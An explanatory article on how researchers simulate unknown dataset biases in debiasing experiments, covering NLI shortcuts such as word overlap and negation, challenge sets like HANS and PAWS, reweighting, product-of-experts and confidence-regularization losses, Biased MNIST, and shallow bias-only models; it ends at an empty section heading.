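# Simulating unknown bias in debiasing experiments by withholding the bias type from training

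## Dataset bias and the methods that correct for a known one

A dataset bias is a feature that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is not part of the task, and that may stop predicting the label in data from elsewhere. A classifier can score well by relying almost entirely on such a feature, but it then fails on examples where the feature no longer predicts the label. Debiasing methods change the training to reduce this reliance. In the language research of 2019 and 2020, the prevailing methods needed a person to describe the feature beforehand. Removing a bias that nobody has described is harder. Researchers simulate this problem by taking a known bias, withholding what they know about it from training, and then testing whether the method has weakened it. These experiments use training sets, tests and loss functions from the work on known biases.

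Much of that work concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a system is given a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers created the large English datasets for this task by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that hypotheses written this way contain clues to their labels. A simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis, which is not enough to do the task properly, still found the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, the two standard datasets. Guessing would give about a third.

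One clue is negation. He, Zha and Wang point out in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) that a worker in a hurry contradicts a sentence by adding "not". Negation words therefore often appear with the label "contradiction", and a model that has learned the link may decide that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats". Counterexamples are scarce. In the split of MultiNLI used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples combine a negation word with the label "entailment".

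The other clue is word overlap. When all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 entailment examples with this overlap in the training data of MultiNLI (MNLI), against 261 with a different label. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can account for those 133 by adding a rule about negation, without comparing what the sentences mean.

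He and colleagues formalize dataset bias by splitting an input x into the biased features b(x) and the part g(x) that truly bears on the label y. Dataset bias is present when p(y | b(x)), the probability of the label given the biased features, differs between the training data and the test data, though the features themselves may be equally common in both. Under this definition, the problem is the link between feature and label, so deleting the feature doesn't solve it. Removing the shared words or the "not" from a sentence also removes its meaning.

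*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) calls an example biased if a model can solve it using only biased features. The label of a biased example is still correct. In an anti-biased example, the feature points to the wrong label, as in a sentence pair with complete word overlap but no entailment.

### Test sets in which the shortcut fails

A test set from the same source as the training data (an in-distribution test) carries the same bias, so the shortcut raises the score there too. Researchers therefore build challenge test sets, in which relying on one particular bias gives wrong answers. These tests are out-of-distribution because the link between feature and label differs from the one in training. Debiasing studies repeatedly use three combinations of training set and challenge set.

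| Task | Training set | Biased feature and the label it predicts | Challenge test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | MNLI, 392,000 sentence pairs | Word overlap → entailment | HANS |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | Quora Question Pairs (QQP), 362,000 pairs | Word overlap → duplicate | PAWS |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | FEVER | Phrases in the claim, such as "did not" → refuted | FEVER-Symmetric |

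McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from templates. The overlap shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. A typical pair where it fails has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. HANS also covers two narrower forms of the shortcut. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"). In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept").

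The four models tested were all trained on MNLI and included BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. All four labelled nearly all the true entailments correctly, but their accuracy on the traps was below 10% in most cases, where chance is 50%. BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

HANS has since become much easier for larger models. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested seven "decision models", which return probabilities over fixed answers and generate no text, on 300 HANS items. The two models with fewer than a billion parameters correctly answered only 16–21% of the traps built on grammatical units. Every model with at least 3 billion parameters avoided that failure.

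Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) noticed that the paraphrase dataset QQP rarely tests word order. Only about 1,000 of its pairs consist of exactly the same words, and only 20% of those are not paraphrases. They built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to supply more pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS pairs drawn from Quora questions. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85% with no loss on QQP. Evidently BERT could use word order, but the original training data contained too few examples that required it.

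FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which each example pairs a claim with evidence and is labelled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone and reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labelled "refutes".

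To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues started with existing pairs of claim and evidence, such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with evidence that supports it. For each, they wrote a second pair with a contrary fact, making Roth American in both claim and evidence. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two refuted pairs, so each claim appears once with each label and a classifier that uses only the claim can do no better than chance. The set has 956 pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the original supported and refuted pairs to 58.3% on the new ones.

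### A bias-only model, built by hand

A known-bias method starts from findings like these. The researcher first trains a bias-only model, a weak classifier that receives only the biased features. If it predicts an example's label correctly and confidently, the example is probably biased. The bias-only model's output then changes how much the main model, the one meant to be robust, learns from each example. At test time the researcher uses only the main model.

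The features come straight from the analysis of the bias. For HANS, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, chose five:

- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether all its words occur in the premise
- what percentage of its words do
- the average distance between the word vectors of the two sentences, matching each word with its nearest counterpart
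- the largest of those distances

The bias-only model was a linear classifier on these five numbers. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a similar list and added the third HANS shortcut as an input feature, checking whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree. For biases in one half of the input, they gave the bias-only model just that half, which was the hypothesis in NLI and the claim in FEVER. They also trained the bias-only and main models together, while Clark and colleagues trained them in sequence.

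He et al. compared three bias-only models on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 35.4% accuracy. The model that received only the hypothesis reached 52.5%, the one that received the words of both sentences without their order reached 66.1%, and the one that used handcrafted overlap and negation features reached 65.4%. He et al. note that an unordered bag of words still carries a good deal of meaning, so part of the second model's success is legitimate. A strong bias-only model will therefore mark some easy examples as biased when they are not.

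Schuster and colleagues weighted each training example, without using a bias-only model, so that no phrase in the claims would correlate with a label in the weighted data. After weighting, claims containing "did not" had the label "refutes" 35% of the time, close to the one third expected for an uninformative phrase.

### Three ways of changing the loss

Let p_b be the bias-only model's probabilities over the labels, p_d the main model's, and y the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_d(y), which is small when the main model assigns high probability to y. Each of the following methods alters this loss.

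**Example reweighting** multiplies the loss of each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label:

loss = −(1 − p_b(y)) · log p_d(y)

This weight comes from Clark and colleagues, who used it as a baseline. Its formula differs from that of Schuster and colleagues' phrase-balancing weights, though later papers often cite the two together. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalised Clark and colleagues' weight by raising it to a power γ, and called the result debiased focal loss. A larger γ suppresses biased examples more strongly.

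**Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the loss on the combination:

loss = −log q(y), where q = softmax(log p_d + log p_b)

Only the main model's parameters change in this step. Clark et al. justify the product by assuming that, given the label, the biased features are independent of the rest of the input. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label is then proportional to the product of two factors. The first is the label's probability given the biased features, divided by its overall frequency. The second is its probability given the rest of the input. If the bias-only model supplies the first factor, training the product encourages the main model to supply the second. He et al. derived the same loss differently, by training the main model to fit whatever the biased model leaves unexplained.

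**Confidence regularization** leaves every example in play and lowers the confidence that the main model should reach on it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a "teacher", a copy of the main model with ordinary training, and record its probabilities p_t. They then flatten these according to how biased the example is:

s(j) = p_t(j)^(1 − p_b(y)) / Σ_k p_t(k)^(1 − p_b(y))

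loss = −Σ_j s(j) · log p_d(j)

When p_b(y) is near 0, the teacher's probabilities stay as they are. When it is near 1, they approach a uniform distribution, and the main model learns to make low-confidence predictions.

Suppose an example has three labels, the first of which is correct, with p_b = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and p_d = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The ordinary loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Reweighting multiplies this loss by 0.10, which reduces it to about 0.09. The product of experts multiplies the two distributions, giving 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015 before normalization. The correct label's share is 0.36/0.39, or about 0.92, so the loss falls to about 0.08. For confidence regularization, suppose the teacher outputs (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). Raising these probabilities to the power 0.10 and renormalizing gives a target of roughly (0.38, 0.31, 0.31). The main model's prediction is already close to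 this target, so training on this example changes it very little.

Now suppose the bias-only model is confidently wrong, as on an anti-biased example, with p_b = (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and the other numbers unchanged.

| | Bias-only model right | Bias-only model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Loss with reweighting | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Loss with product of experts | 0.08 | 2.72 |
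| Confidence regularization: target for the correct label | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Reweighting can only reduce the weight of examples. Product of experts also raises the loss on anti-biased examples, because the main model has to outweigh the bias model's confident error when their predictions are combined.

Clark and colleagues tested reweighting and the product of experts on MNLI by planting an artificial token that ruled out one label without revealing which of the other two was correct. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal and reweighting reached only 70.4% accuracy on test data with the token randomised. The product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model whose training data had no such bias. However, the product of experts is vulnerable because it relies on the independence assumption.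 When Clark and colleagues added a second token that signalled whether the first was reliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution, and accuracy dropped to 71.9%. The learned-mixin, a variant that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each input, reached 75.8% in the same setting.

The three losses give similar gains on HANS. Clark and colleagues raised BERT's score from 62.4% to 69.2% with reweighting and to 67.9% with the product of experts, but lost about one point on MNLI. *Mind the Trade-off* reports that confidence regularization raised the score from 61.1% to 69.1% with no loss on MNLI. HANS scores vary a good deal between training runs (the product of experts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs there), so a gap of a point or two is little evidence that one method is better than another.

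The trade-off is sharper on PAWS. BERT labelled 9.8% of the non-duplicate pairs correctly. The product of experts raised this to 49.9%, but accuracy on the true duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularization labelled 91.0% of the duplicates correctly but only 19.8% of the non-duplicates. Utama and colleagues attribute the difficulty to QQP, where almost 80% of the training examples can be solved by word overlap alone. Down-weighting those examples leaves little to learn from.

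These losses remain in use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied the product of experts to RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and raised its HANS accuracy from 74% without debiasing to 78%. The higher starting accuracy comes from the model itself.

### Someone has to name the bias first

All of these gains depend on what the researcher knew before training. Karimi Mahabadi et al. write that without access to out-of-distribution data, "we need to know a priori about the possible types of shortcuts". He et al. make the stronger claim that good performance on the shifted data is impossible without additional information about the bias.

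A method that corrects for one known bias gives little protection against another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI using the product of experts with a hypothesis-only bias model. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. On HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, accuracy was 60.4%, no better than the 61.9% from ordinary training. When the bias-only model used overlap features instead, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on HANS but only 0.4 on those MNLI examples. Using both bias-only models raised accuracy by 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the MNLI examples. The approach therefore extends to several biases if someone can list them.

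Listing a dataset's biases is slow. McCoy and colleagues had to guess which syntactic shortcuts a model might learn and then write templates to test for them, and Schuster and colleagues had to search FEVER's claims for telltale phrases. Each analysis applies to one dataset, and a new dataset may contain patterns that nobody has looked for. Ravuru and Srivastava recently gave part of this search to a language model, which proposes candidate patterns as short programs that are then tested statistically and causally. On MNLI, their system rediscovered the overlap and negation biases. It cannot find biases that are hard to write as short programs, such as those of topic or style.

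In their 2020 paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues kept all three losses but replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a shallow model that needs no hand-picked features.

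## What it means to treat a bias as unknown, and why experiments do so

Utama and colleagues call a dataset bias unknown when the information about its features is too imprecise for existing debiasing methods to identify the examples that are probably biased. People may still know something about such a bias. For instance, a researcher may suspect that crowd workers' writing habits give away the labels in a new dataset. This suspicion is too vague to show which sentence pairs to down-weight, so nobody can build a bias-only model from it, and the bias counts as unknown. The definition also depends on which methods are available, so the same bias would count as known if a new method could work from the suspicion alone.

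A bias can be unknown to the algorithm, to the experimenter or to the whole field. It is unknown to the algorithm if nothing in the training data, loss or settings indicates what it is. It is unknown to the experimenter if the person training the model has never heard of it, even if others have published work on it. Experiments that simulate unknown bias withhold the type of bias only from the algorithm. Utama and colleagues knew about word overlap throughout, and used it to check their shallow models after training. They concede in a footnote that this may seem to conflict with treating the bias as unknown.

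ImageNet, the most popular benchmark in computer vision, contained a bias unknown to the field until Li, Evtimov and colleagues described it in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). Many of its training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of its validation photos of cartons do. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, the model's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled many other objects as cartons.

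### What information a method receives

Much of the later research comes from computer vision and describes biases in terms of groups, where a group is one combination of label and biased feature. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photos, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so waterbirds on land form a small group. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Bias labels record each example's biased feature, which in Waterbirds is the background. Methods differ in how much of this information they need.

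| Information about the bias | Typical method | How the method works |
|---|---|---|
| Bias labels on the training data | Group DRO | Trains the model to reduce its loss on the worst group |
| Bias labels on validation data only | Just Train Twice (JTT) | Trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong; researchers use the bias labels to choose the settings |
| A named bias type, no labels | ReBias | For a texture bias, uses a network that sees only small patches of the image, and trains the main model to differ from it |
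| A general belief that biases are simple | uLA | Uses the predictions of a simple linear classifier in place of bias labels |
| Nothing | Mixup | Trains on blends of two images and their labels |

The hand-built bias-only models for word overlap belong in the same category as ReBias because they require naming the bias but not labeling examples. The shallow model of Utama and colleagues, which relies on the assumption that a model learns superficial patterns first, belongs in the same category as uLA.

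Researchers disagree about whether some methods treat the bias as unknown, often because they differ on whether tuning with bias labels counts as using them. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one model to exaggerate the bias and a second to focus on the examples that are hard for the first. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists LfF as needing neither bias labels nor a named bias type. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) instead lists it among the methods that need bias labels for validation, and presents uLA, which is designed to avoid them in both training and validation. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes having no bias labels at either stage as the hardest but also the most realistic setting.

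Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can mitigate shortcuts without some built-in assumption, so they chose to work on biases whose types are given. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also treats an assumption as necessary, and gives simplicity as a common choice. A method for unknown biases therefore relies on a claim about biases in general instead of a description of one bias, and it can fail when that claim is false.

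Giving a method more information about the bias does not reliably improve its score. Lee and colleagues compared methods on Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts which digit it is. With 0.5% anti-biased examples in training, LfF reached 62.0% accuracy on unbiased test data, compared with 36.7% for EnD, which uses bias labels, 34.6% for ordinary training and 21.6% for ReBias. On Waterbirds with the same share of anti-biased examples, EnD reached 65.5%, ordinary training 64.2% and LfF 59.8%.

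### The argument for withholding a known bias

The case for simulating ignorance has three premises:

1. New datasets contain biases that nobody has discovered.
2. If the method receives a description of the bias, the experiment tests only the easier half of the problem, which is to correct for a bias once someone has found it.
3. Researchers can score a method only against a bias that someone can measure.

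It follows that researchers who want to test the whole problem must take a bias they can measure and hide it from the method.

Some dataset builders try to prevent biases by filtering out examples that simple models solve easily, or by having people write examples that fool a model. Utama and colleagues argue that these datasets may still contain hidden patterns, and cite earlier work that found some. The ImageNet watermark is stronger evidence, since it went unreported even though thousands of researchers had used the dataset. Training on more data did not remove the bias either. CLIP, which was trained on at least hundreds of millions of web images, recognised cartons 12 to 16 percentage points more often after Li and colleagues added the watermark. This is only one example, so it does not show how common such biases are.

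Correcting for a disclosed bias can also be hard, so calling it "the easier half" is open to dispute. In the Biased MNIST experiments described below, some methods failed even with every bias labelled. But a test that discloses the bias leaves out the search for it, and errors in that search carry over into the correction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested the same correction methods with true group labels and with labels from SpRAy, an automatic tool. The methods usually corrected less well with SpRAy's labels, which were less accurate.

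Researchers could score models without a measurable bias by testing them on other datasets for the same task, as Utama and colleagues also did. Such a test can show that a model has become more robust, but a gain may have many causes, and researchers can't tell from the score which bias the method weakened. A challenge test set isolates one cause. Researchers could also wait for someone to discover a new bias. Li and colleagues used watermarks to test models whose developers could not have prepared for that test, so the bias really was unknown when the models were trained. But researchers comparing methods today can't produce a discovery on demand, and once someone publishes a bias, the next developer can prepare for it.

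Even if all three premises hold, withholding the bias type may waste information, since practitioners often know something about their data. Experiments can address this objection by testing methods both with and without that knowledge. Utama and colleagues did this with the same losses, which gives an estimate of how much performance is lost when the bias is unknown. Two other doubts are harder to settle. Researchers' knowledge of the bias may still influence their choice of settings, and a bias they already understand may not resemble one that nobody has found.

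### One bias disclosed, the others hidden

Real datasets usually contain several biases, so a researcher who names one may leave others in place. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a dataset to measure what happens to those others. Each image in their Biased MNIST is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and the task is to recognise the digit. Seven other variables correlate with it:

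- the background colour
- the colour of the digit
- its position in the grid
- the shape of the distracting objects in the other cells
- the colour of those objects
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each variable has ten possible values, each paired with a different digit. In training, a variable takes the value paired with the digit 70% of the time and one of the other nine values the rest of the time. In the test set, each value appears 10% of the time, so none of the variables helps predict the digit.

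Shrestha and colleagues disclosed one variable at a time to five methods that use bias labels. Group upweighting weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Group DRO focuses training on the group where the model performs worst. RUBi uses a bias-only model to shift the loss towards examples that cannot be solved from the bias alone. LNL penalises the main model if a second network can recover the bias from the main model's internal features. IRMv1 is designed to learn features on which a single classifier is optimal in every group. The study also tested two methods that receive no bias labels, LfF and spectral decoupling. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs so that one dominant feature does not prevent the model from learning others.

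For each variable, the majority/minority difference is the accuracy on images where the variable has its usual value for that digit, minus the accuracy on the remaining images. A large gap means the model relies on the variable. The gaps below, in percentage points, are from the runs where background colour was the disclosed variable.

| Method | Unbiased accuracy (%) | Gap for background colour (disclosed) | Gap for digit colour (hidden) | Gap for distractor shape (hidden) |
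|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 30.0 |
| Group upweighting | 39.0 | 3.1 | 37.3 | 35.6 |
| Group DRO | 32.8 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| RUBi | 47.9 | 4.2 | 34.2 | 32.6 |
| LNL | 44.0 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| IRMv1 | 38.0 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| LfF (no bias labels) | 56.6 | 15.8 | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Spectral decoupling (no bias labels) | 41.3 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 34.2 |

Group upweighting and RUBi nearly eliminated the gap for background colour but still relied on the hidden variables about as much as an ordinary model did. Group DRO showed the same pattern more weakly. LNL and IRMv1 showed little difference between disclosed and hidden variables.

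A small accuracy gap between image groups can also be misleading. With group upweighting, accuracy on images with the usual background fell from 70.3% to 42.0%, while accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds stayed at about 39%. The gap shrank because the model lost a shortcut, without getting any better at recognising digits. RUBi, by contrast, raised accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds from 39.1% to 47.7%.

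The results depended heavily on which variable Shrestha and colleagues disclosed. RUBi's accuracy ranged from 24.0% with digit colour to 49.5% with distractor colour. Averaged over all seven choices, the accuracy of all five methods was below the 42.0% of ordinary training, ranging from 27.2% for Group DRO to 40.6% for LNL. But on CelebA, a set of face photos in which gender predicts whether hair is blond, three of the five raised accuracy from 80.3% to between 87.2% and 88.5%. A benchmark with one main bias can therefore make a method look more general than it is.

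LfF had the highest score on Biased MNIST, 56.6%, without any bias labels. But Shrestha and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with the same balance as the test set, so tuning used information about the biases that they had withheld from training.

Digit position was an exception, with a gap of only 6.7 points under ordinary training, probably because convolutional networks make little use of position. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that give the network coordinates, the range of gaps across the methods rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points. Whether a correlation in the data becomes a bias in the model therefore depends partly on the architecture, so a list of the correlations is not enough to identify the model's biases.

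Disclosing more of the biases did not help. Shrestha and colleagues disclosed the variables one by one, starting with the one that the ordinary model exploited most. Even with all seven disclosed, the five methods still scored below ordinary training. One likely reason is that the number of groups grows tenfold with each added variable and reaches ten million with seven, which leaves most groups without training examples.

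The number of groups also mattered on GQA-OOD, a test of answering questions about photographs that separates common answers from rare ones within each kind of question, such as questions about the colour of bags. Ordinary training scored 44.8%, averaged over common and rare answers. With two groups, where the disclosed variable only marked an answer as common or rare, IRMv1 scored 47.2% and Group DRO 46.9%. With 133,328 narrowly defined groups, IRMv1 fell to 33.8%, Group DRO to 19.4% and LNL to 10.7%. Spectral decoupling reached 46.9% without bias labels. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gains of about two points are weak evidence, but the losses are too large to dismiss as noise.

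*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) later supported the finding about hidden biases. In its experiment, each image showed an ordinary photograph above a coloured digit or item of clothing. The model had to classify the photograph, but both the type of the lower image and its colour correlated with the correct class. The researchers provided labels for the type but not for the colour. DFR, which retrains a model's last layer on data balanced by group, did 34.55% worse than a version that received both labels when the colour matched the class 95% of the time. Their own method, EVaLS, instead retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples with high and low loss. It beat DFR without using the type or colour labels. It also beat a variant of itself whose settings they had chosen using the type labels.

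Correcting for one bias can even make a model worse on some groups. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a linear model. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct label, subtracts the strengths of those that point away from it, and answers correctly if the total is positive.

Suppose the genuine feature has strength 1, bias A has 1.5 and bias B has 1, and the answer is correct when the total is positive. If A misleads and B helps, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. Removing B lowers it to −0.5, so the answer becomes wrong. If both biases mislead, removing B raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model removing more biases never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. The proof concerns edits that completely randomise a biased feature, such as replacing an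 image's background, so it applies only by analogy to the reweighting methods that Shrestha and colleagues tested.

### Social biases in language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for similar side effects in language models, but they studied social bias (a preference for stereotypes) rather than label shortcuts. Label shortcuts matter because they lead to wrong answers, whereas this test of social bias has no correct answer, and the model should ideally prefer neither the stereotype nor its opposite. The two can overlap. For example, if gender predicts the label in a hiring dataset, a classifier trained on it can learn a shortcut that is also a social bias.

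The test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical continuation than to the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage on which it assigns a higher probability to at least one of the two relevant continuations than to the unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, multiplies the language modelling score by min(SS, 100 − SS)/50.

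Chand and colleagues applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. They targeted race, religion, gender and profession in turn, for a total of 160 experiments, and measured all four biases each time. The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases, but it worsened significantly on the other biases in 31.5% of evaluations. For instance, targeting race lowered the average score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 points for profession.

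A lower combined score does not always mean more bias. For example, a model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers the language modelling score to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5, even though the model is less biased. The stereotype scores alone give more direct evidence, and they also show many cases where the targeted bias fell while another rose. The effects were most extreme for religion, in both directions, but StereoSet has only 78 items on religion, so a few changed answers can move that score a lot.

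## How biased examples are found without being told the bias

Most methods for unknown biases rely on a shallow model, which researchers keep weak by giving it little data, few parameters or little training time. They expect it to learn little beyond the easiest patterns that predict the label. As with the hand-built bias-only model, they treat the examples it confidently gets right as biased. If it is confident but wrong, they treat the example as anti-biased, because an easy pattern has probably pointed to the wrong label.

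### Which biases a network learns first

All of this assumes that the bias is easier to learn than the task. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption by swapping the two. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour on Colored MNIST, with digit and colour matching in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the digit network scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. The colour network scored 99.97%, almost the same as without the correlation. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it harms performance and benign if it doesn't. They attribute the difference to colour being easier to learn than shape, so a network trained to name the colour doesn't need to use the digit.

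Malignant and benign biases also look different during training. With a malignant bias, the loss on biased examples quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on anti-biased examples rises at first, and starts to fall only when the loss on biased examples is near zero. With a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in medical images whose source correlated with pneumonia. A model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, but a model trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

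Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for tasks with two labels, using a standard mathematical approximation of how wide networks train. Let α be the share of training examples in which the biased feature agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the biased and the genuine feature. The network learns the bias first if

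β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

For a period early in training, the loss computed from the network's expected output can be below log 2 (the loss of a coin-flip guess) for biased examples and above it for anti-biased ones. For this to happen, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine feature if it agrees with the label 95% of the time, but five times as strong if it agrees 60% of the time. Early losses are therefore a much better guide to frequent biases than to weak correlations.

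In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning from Failure* (2020), one referee objected that the assumption is itself human knowledge. Colour is a nuisance when the task is to read digits but the target when the task is to sort by colour, and the network learns the two features in the same order in both cases. Another referee pointed out that a bias may be malignant under one architecture or learning rate and benign under another. Shrestha and colleagues later found something similar with digit position.

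### The shallow model of Utama and colleagues

Utama and colleagues limit the amount of data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the training set, 2,000 examples for MNLI or 500 for QQP.
2. Train a copy of the main model, BERT, on this sample for several epochs (passes through the data), three for MNLI and four for QQP.
3. Run this shallow model on the remaining training examples and record p_b(y), the probability it gives to the correct label of each.
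4. Train the main model with one of the three debiasing losses, using these probabilities where the hand-built model's would have gone.

The shallow model scores only examples it was not trained on. This matters because it may have memorised its 2,000 training examples after several passes, and high confidence on those would not be evidence of bias.

The idea came from an experiment in which Utama and colleagues added an artificial bias to MNLI. They attached a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, using 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The number matched the true label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of these examples, depending on the run. They also built two test sets in which every example had a number, a biased set where it was always right and an anti-biased set where it was always wrong. The sentences in the two sets were comparable, so any difference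 in accuracy had to come from the number. Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy approached 100% on the biased set and 0% on the anti-biased set. The pattern was clearest when the number was right in 90% of the numbered training examples.

This is strong evidence that BERT learns a very easy shortcut early, even one present in under a third of the data. It is weaker evidence about natural biases such as word overlap, because detecting overlap requires comparing two sentences, while a single digit that indicates the label is about the easiest pattern to learn.

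Stopping BERT early was not enough to produce a useful shallow model. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most of the probabilities it gave to its chosen label were around 0.4, barely above the one third of a random guess. Three passes through 2,000 examples made it far more confident. Engineers normally regard overconfidence as a defect, but the debiasing losses depend on it. If the shallow model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on a biased example and 0.3 on an anti-biased one, example reweighting assigns them weights of 0.6 and 0.7, which hardly changes the training. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the weights are 0.05 and 0.97. The product of experts also depends on confident predictions, since it becomes ordinary training when the shallow model gives every label the same probability.

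Utama and colleagues therefore looked for a sample size and number of epochs that met two conditions, both of which can be checked on the training data alone. The shallow model had to label about 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly, and more than 90% of its predictions had to have a probability above 0.9.

Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on MNLI, each on a different random sample of 2,000 examples, to check whether the models varied much with the sample. They split the development set into easy examples, which a hand-built bias-only model labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it got wrong. When the hand-built model used word overlap, the shallow models scored 79–85% on the easy examples and 56–59% on the hard ones. When it used only the hypothesis, they scored 72–77% and 48–50%. So the shallow models consistently picked up both known biases. One additional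 run failed to learn anything and guessed at random, but such failures are easy to notice and discard. The ten models' scores on the hard examples were well above the one third expected from guessing, so they must also have learned other biases or some of the actual task. There is no way to tell which from this procedure.

Because a shallow model can capture several biases at once, it marks more examples for down-weighting than a hand-built model does. Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the shallow model's predictions to recover some of that lost training data. They raise the probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescale them to sum to 1. If the shallow model's probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, with the first label correct, the example's weight rises from 0.05 to about 0.10 by the end of training. Lowering the power to 0 undid the debiasing.

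### Other ways to keep a model weak

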